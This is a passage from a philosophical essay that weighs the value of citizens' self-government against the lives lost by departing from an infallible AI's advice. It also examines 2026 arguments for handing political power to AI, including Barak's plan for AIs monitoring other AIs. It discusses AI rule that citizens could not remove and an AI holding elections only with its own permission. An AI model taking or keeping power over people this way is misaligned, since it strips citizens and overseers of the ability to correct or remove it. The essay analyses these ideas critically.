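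A threshold deals with the plague, because people's decisions would take priority only over losses short of a catastrophe. Suppose the threshold is 20,000 lives a year. It would allow voters to choose the deadlier health budget, which loses 10,000 lives, and also a road safety law that loses 15,000. But together these losses exceed the threshold. The threshold therefore has to apply to the combined losses from everything voters decide, and then it is unclear which decision they must give up.

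Christiano, in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), sets a different kind of limit, which doesn't depend on how many people die. He thinks a majority has authority because democracy publicly treats citizens as equals. The majority loses that authority when it publicly treats some citizens as inferiors, for example by taking away their basic liberties or leaving them without a decent minimum to live on. It might keep its authority after passing a budget that led to 10,000 more deaths from illnesses that could strike anyone, but it would lose that authority by refusing treatment to a despised minority, even if only fifty people died as a result.

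A fixed amount and a threshold both justify losses up to some figure, but they give different answers when an AI would take over only a small part of government. Suppose self-government is worth 5,000 lives a year, and setting the rules for prescription drugs accounts for a hundredth of that value. If the value is a fixed amount, citizens should hand over the drug rules if that would save more than 50 lives a year. If 5,000 is a threshold, they should keep the drug rules even if 4,000 more people would die each year, because any part of self-government takes priority over any loss below the threshold. The first answer is much more sensible, and most democracies already leave such rules largely to experts.

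On the fourth view, the value of deciding grows with the importance of the decision, as choosing a spouse matters more than choosing breakfast. Write S for everything at stake, and suppose that deciding for oneself is worth a share k of it. If voters lose a share m by choosing badly, they should keep the free vote when

k × S ≥ m × S, or simply k ≥ m

The size of the stakes cancels out. Say the advised budget would save 200,000 lives a year and the voters' budget 190,000, so that m is 5%. If k is also 5%, the free vote just passes. It would also just pass in a war with two million lives at stake if the voters' strategy cost 100,000 of them.

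That is hard to accept, as the comparison with marriage shows. A person has a strong claim to choose her spouse because the marriage is a large part of her own life. A mistake that would kill more strangers raises the stakes without strengthening the voter's claim to decide. The fourth view is therefore plausible for questions that shape a people's common life, such as whether to join another country, but implausible for policies that affect how many people die in hospitals.

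Anderson (2009), in *Democracy: Instrumental vs. Non-Instrumental Value*, argues that democracy has intrinsic value, but that this value depends on democracy also being useful. Friends may enjoy cooking together for its own sake, for example, but it would lose much of its point if nobody could eat the result. If she is right, P may shrink as the outcome loss grows, because a vote that reliably produces bad laws has less of the value that was supposed to make up for them.

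For the health budget, then, the best of the four views is that the surviving values can justify a loss up to a fixed amount, within Christiano's limits on how a majority may treat a minority. That amount should be set per citizen, because a country with a tenth of the population would have a tenth as many self-governing people, and the same risk to each of them would kill 1,000 instead of 10,000.

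### What the loss costs each citizen

Suppose the country has 50 million people. If everyone is equally exposed, the voters' budget adds 1 in 5,000 to each person's annual risk of dying. That is about one and a half times an American's annual risk of dying on the roads. Over an eighty-year life, the added risk comes to roughly 1 in 60.

Economists price small risks by looking at how much money people accept for bearing them. If workers take an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death for $1,000 more in pay, then 10,000 of them together receive $10 million for one expected death. American regulators use somewhat higher figures, but $10 million per life keeps the arithmetic simple. The outcome loss is then $100 billion a year, or $2,000 per person, so a family of four would be paying $8,000 a year for citizens to choose their own health budget.

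Some people would think a $2,000 loss was worth it. Many households spend as much on a car they could do without, and a country in which people felt the budget was theirs might be a better place to live. But that is the loss from one decision. If voters did equally badly on roads, schools, policing and defense, the total would be several times larger, while the value of governing themselves would not grow in proportion. Experiments in which people paid for control don't help much in judging losses of this size, because the premiums were small and mostly bought control over the participants' own earnings.

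The risk may also be spread very unequally. Suppose only 100,000 patients, all with the same illness, bear it. There are still 10,000 deaths, but each patient's risk is now 1 in 10. At $10 million per life, that risk is valued at $1 million per patient, and even this is too low, because the method works only for small risks. A worker who accepts $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death would probably refuse $1 million for a 1 in 10 risk.

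How the patients became ill partly determines whether it matters that so few people bear the risk. If the illness strikes at random, each citizen has a 1 in 500 chance of being one of the 100,000, and one patient in ten dies, so each citizen's risk of death is again 1 in 5,000. Before anyone fell ill, all citizens faced the same risk and could have agreed to it. If the illness is hereditary, most citizens never faced that risk. They would be choosing their own budget at no risk to themselves, while a tenth of the patients died each year. A majority that did this knowingly could hardly claim to treat the patients as equals, and on Christiano's view its decision might have no authority over them.

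### Who may accept the loss?

An adult may take a 1 in 5,000 risk for something she cares about, and mountaineers take much larger ones. Voters also take the risk on behalf of other people, and they have less right to do so for some of those people than for others.

If a fifth of the population are children and everyone faces the same risk, about 2,000 of those who die each year will be children. Parents often expose their children to small risks, for example by driving them to see their grandparents, but the children usually benefit too. Children would also benefit from self-government, since they would grow up to vote, but the 2,000 would die before they could. Parents who ran this risk mainly because they liked deciding things themselves would be putting their own interest first.

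Foreigners gain nothing from citizens' authorship of a decision. Suppose citizens vote on a dam, and the design they prefer will one day flood a valley across the border and kill 10,000 people. The citizens' authorship cannot make up for the deaths of people who had no part in the decision, so the left-hand side of the rule is zero for the people in the valley. Giving less foreign aid than the advisor recommended would be different. Most people think a country may decline some sacrifices for strangers, but may not kill them for the sake of its own self-government.

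Future people will suffer from the bad laws that a free vote produces, but they will also inherit either the right to vote or an AI that nobody can remove. The present generation cannot ask them what they would prefer, so it has a reason to avoid losses that they could not repair, such as ruined soil and perhaps permanent AI rule.

### Having the vote and using it

So far the price has been that of a free vote in which citizens choose the worse budget every year. They lose lives only when they depart from the advice, so the cost of keeping the vote is

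chance of departing from the advice × loss when they do

If they chose the worse budget one year in twenty, the average loss would be 500 lives a year, or $100 per person. If they habitually adopted the AI's recommendation, the loss would be zero.

Most of the values that survive the stipulation of infallibility depend on citizens having the power to decide, whether or not they use it. Citizens who could vote the other way can refuse a law they find monstrous, enforce their claim to govern themselves and change their minds about how far to defer, even if they never reject a budget. A society that moves from AI rule to habitual adoption gains all this without any loss of life. If its citizens then vote for the worse budget, 10,000 more people die each year and the further gain is much smaller, perhaps a budget that better expresses the citizens' own character.

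A power may be worth having even if people ought never to use it. A happily married woman may be glad that the law allows divorce, although she has no intention of getting one, because it means she continues her marriage by choice. Citizens also need not treat every departure from the advice as forbidden. If no lives depend on the choice of an anthem or a public holiday, they can choose a worse one and lose very little.

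A more serious objection is that people who have a power sometimes use it badly. The advisor, which is always right about facts, could forecast how often voters would do so. The worst cases might be rare, but they would count against the voters by the same arithmetic that counted against a slightly fallible AI. If there were a 1% chance each year that voters would panic in a pandemic and cause two million deaths, keeping the vote would lead to an average of 20,000 deaths a year.

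Voting also takes time. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), Bentham's Bulldog (the pseudonym of Matthew Adelstein), who favors handing most high-stakes decisions to AI, argues that future threats may call for decisions faster than any human can make them. If an epidemic kills 100 people a day until a plan takes effect, 1,400 people die during a two-week campaign, even if everybody then votes for the right plan. So habitual adoption can still involve serious losses. Citizens could reduce them by letting the advised plan take effect at once in an emergency and voting on it afterwards.

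Citizens could try to prevent panic by giving up the power to overrule the AI. In an interview with Forethought, Adelstein discussed whether a handover should be reversible or whether people should "tie ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. With an infallible advisor, an irreversible handover would prevent every harmful departure from its advice, but it would also remove the power that seemed worth keeping. A constitution could instead require two votes a year apart before citizens took back emergency powers, which would let a determined electorate reclaim them but not within a week of panic.

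### What people say they would give up

In *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes among citizens in Brazil, France, and the United States* (2023), Adserà, Arenas and Boix asked people in those countries to choose between imaginary societies. The societies differed in whether they held free elections and in other respects, such as the respondent's own income. From these choices, the researchers estimated that the average respondent would accept a society without free elections only if her income at least tripled.

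Someone earning $40,000 a year would then be turning down an extra $80,000, which is forty times the $2,000 that the worse health budget costs her. At face value, the free vote easily passes the test. But most people associate a society without elections with censors and secret police, whatever else the description includes, so part of the $80,000 probably reflects a wish to avoid an ordinary dictatorship. People also tend to demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and nobody earning $40,000 could pay $80,000. The respondents were also giving up their own income, not a stranger's medical treatment.

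Even if none of this mattered, the figure would measure what having elections is worth, and habitually adopting the AI's advice keeps elections in place. The study therefore gives some support to preferring habitual adoption to AI rule, but almost none to voting for a budget that everyone knows is worse.

Anticolonial movements faced something closer to a choice between self-rule and good administration. The Filipino leader Manuel Quezon reportedly said that he would rather have a government run like hell by Filipinos than one run like heaven by Americans. The motto of the newspaper Kwame Nkrumah founded in the Gold Coast, now Ghana, was "We prefer self-government with danger to servitude in tranquillity." In 1958, more than 95% of voters in Guinea rejected membership of the new French Community, even though Charles de Gaulle had made clear that France would withdraw its support if they did.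 French officials soon left and took much of their equipment with them.

Unlike survey respondents, these people took real risks, but they were not choosing between self-rule and perfect government. Colonial administrations had used forced labor and kept the best jobs for Europeans, so their subjects had good reason to doubt that foreigners would govern them well. They also objected to living under people who considered them inferior, and an AI that belongs to no nation would not put them in that position. Quezon added that a bad Filipino government could always be changed. That is partly an argument about correcting mistakes, and that part does not apply to a ruler that makes none. In Guinea, a well-organized party campaigned for independence, and many of its supporters may have expected to be better off.

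When the Comoro Islands voted on independence in 1974, however, most voters on the island of Mayotte chose to remain with France, partly because they feared rule by the larger islands. Stilz's imaginary colony with a reformed government avoids more of these complications than any real case, but she cannot tell us how large a loss its people would accept to leave. The historical cases are good evidence that people will accept hardship to escape rule by outsiders who look down on them, but little evidence of what a vote is worth when there are no such outsiders.

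### An advisor that counts self-government

An advisor that was also infallible about P could determine both quantities the rule compares. If citizens would gain more from deciding unaided than patients would lose, it might even recommend a vote and withhold its judgment of the budgets until afterward.

Bentham's Bulldog relies on an AI of this kind to answer the worry that handover would disenfranchise people. He argues that if losing political power is as bad as critics think, AIs that reason better than we do about morality will probably recognize this. For instance, if the long-term future would go best with little central direction, they would allow that.

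The argument supports asking the AI more strongly than it supports obeying it. If the AI knows how much self-government is worth, people lose very little by asking it before they hand over any power. If it advises them to keep the vote, they avoid a mistake, and if it advises them to hand over power, they can still decide what to do.

Bentham's Bulldog would go beyond advice because he expects people to ignore it. He thinks most people would not care much if a superintelligent AI told them that the suffering of wild animals mattered enormously. He also notes that people seldom defer to experts on non-factual questions. Common knowledge that the advisor was infallible would lead people to believe its advice, but they might still be indifferent to it. So the dispute depends partly on how often citizens would depart from good advice, which is one of the two numbers needed to calculate the loss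 from keeping the vote.

A vote that people have kept also differs from one that an AI has given back, as Zhou hopes it might. A self-counting AI in power would hold elections only as long as they did more good than harm, so citizens would be voting with its permission. If self-government is valuable partly because it gives citizens the last word on who decides, the AI could restore that part of the value only by giving up its power to cancel the next election.

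Even an advisor with no opinion about P might sometimes have to leave a choice to the people. Goldstein and Salib's *Liberalism Forever* defends markets with the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that people cannot put into words much of what a planner needs to know, and reveal it only when they choose between goods at real prices. On a stronger version, some of this knowledge does not exist until they choose. An infallible advisor could not be expected to know a preference that nobody had formed yet. If the residents of a new town will find out what sort of park they want only by arguing about it, the advisor's correct answer would be that the best park depends on what they decide. Hayek's argument has little bearing on the health budget, though, because patients already know that they want to live.

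### The 2026 case for handover

The people arguing over handover in 2026 have much more in mind than the gains and losses of a health budget. Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'*, reports that Scott Alexander's essay "Against Against Handover" distinguishes successionists from handoverists. Successionists think that AI should replace humanity as ruler of the Earth, even at the expense of human interests. Handoverists put human interests first but think that aligned AIs in control may serve them best. Alexander finds handoverism plausible and describes five versions of it, with names such as "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels" and "Night Watchman". The Night Watchman is the godlike AI that Zhou rejects. According to Parekh, Teslo estimates that 30 to 40% of people working on AI safety outside the big companies hold some version of handoverism.

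Handover is easiest to accept if one thinks of the state as a service provider. Few people want a say in how the water company runs its pumps as long as the water is clean and cheap, and they might feel the same about a government that kept them healthy and safe. On this picture, P is close to zero and the case for handover is essentially Arneson's. The picture fits hospitals fairly well but fits a state's apology for past wrongs badly, because nobody can buy remorse. Dissatisfied customers can also often change supplier or do without, whereas a state sends the police to people who refuse what it provides.

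Bentham's Bulldog makes a more ambitious case. He expects AIs to become more virtuous than people, much more intelligent and much faster. He would not give power to just any AI. There should be strong evidence that it has no hidden aims, and it should be good at philosophy, stable in its preferences, willing to revise its values for good reasons and tested on smaller tasks, such as running a company. He then offers several replies to the complaint about disenfranchisement:

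- **The vote may have only instrumental value.** We already leave most decisions to elected representatives and do not let children vote, and nobody thinks that people who know nothing about cancer should have a say in which treatments to develop.
- **Keeping AI out of power may disenfranchise more beings.** If conscious digital minds come to outnumber human beings enormously, a government of humans alone would deny political rights to almost everyone.
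- **Humans could keep what they care about most.** They might have unfettered control of the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe.
- **The stakes are too large.** He cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that there could be a quadrillion times more digital minds than humans, and concludes that handover could benefit billions of beings for every person who lost political power.

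The first reply's examples of representatives and children are weak, because voters can dismiss their representatives and children grow up. Cancer research is a better example, but it concerns a technical question on which most voters would gladly take advice, and they could take it without losing their right to vote.

The argument from numbers is much stronger, because the beings who would bear the losses from human self-government get no share in it, like the foreigners below the dam. Zhou offers a partial answer, that humans are right to put people first, as parents are right to put their children first. But partiality has to be extreme to make a difference here. If one person's interests counted for as much as those of a million digital minds, the interests of a billion digital minds would still count for a thousand times as much as hers. Enough digital minds would outweigh any fixed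 value that self-government has per citizen, so anyone who accepts the numbers and still rejects handover has to give humans something close to absolute priority.

The numbers are open to doubt because they assume that digital minds can be conscious, that people will create them in vast quantities and that AIs would look after them better than humans would. Even if all this is true, the obvious remedy is to give digital minds the vote, which Bentham's Bulldog himself calls one of the more promising ways to hand over power. This would expand democracy rather than replace it with AI rule. Humans would keep their votes and lose only their majority. However, Goldstein and Salib point out that AI voters would be easy to copy. If a party could create a million supporters overnight, elections would be meaningless, so such a democracy would need new rules about who counts as a voter.

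The compromise over the solar system would leave the health budget to humans, since hospitals are on Earth, and 10,000 patients a year could still die because of the voters' choice. Bentham's Bulldog offers the compromise because he thinks nearly all the value at stake is outside the solar system. It lets people control the decisions that shape their own lives, but not those in which their mistakes would harm the most others. This is close to what the weighing rule recommends, though patients could object that the voters' mistakes harm them too.

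Goldstein and Salib would rather keep markets and democracy, even in a future of advanced AI and space colonies. They think writers on the far future spend too much effort describing the best outcomes and too little on the institutions through which people might find them. Their example is Karl Marx, who saw real dangers in industrial capitalism, such as falling wages and the concentration of capital, and concluded that society needed a radical transition. Instead, property rights and free contracts produced growth, and elected governments built the welfare state, in ways nobody could have planned.

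Goldstein and Salib argue that democracy improves decisions, encourages governments to provide public goods, makes revolution less likely, corrects errors, and helps people who reasonably disagree to reach compromises. The arguments about better decisions and correcting errors have already lost their force against an infallible AI, which would also provide public goods better than voters do. Poor citizens may revolt if they doubt that the rich will keep a promise to share, and voting lets them enforce that promise. They would have less need to enforce the promises of an AI that everybody knew would treat them fairly. Compromise keeps its value on questions without a right answer. Most of this defense therefore fails under the stipulation, because it appeals to democracy's results.

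Mowshowitz agrees with the critics that handover is deeply unwanted, but he thinks the proposed alternatives either involve something worse or would not last long. The only better option he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI. He discusses a plan by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants humans to stay in charge by using well-behaved AIs to monitor the others and keep ahead of them. Even that plan would require limiting the speed of progress, and Mowshowitz writes that Barak does not know a good way to set the limit.

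If he is right about instability, habitual adoption may be a worse arrangement than it looks. Citizens with an infallible advisor might give up the vote without being forced to, and without the advisor seeking power, because they had grown tired of elections that always end the same way or feared that a rival country without elections would act faster. If the vote would probably disappear within a generation or two, never building the advisor might be the only way to keep self-government for good. The outcome loss would then be everything its advice could have achieved, including the 10,000 lives a year from the health budget. To make that choice, citizens would need to know how long their vote would last, but only the advisor could tell them for certain, and they would not have built it yet.
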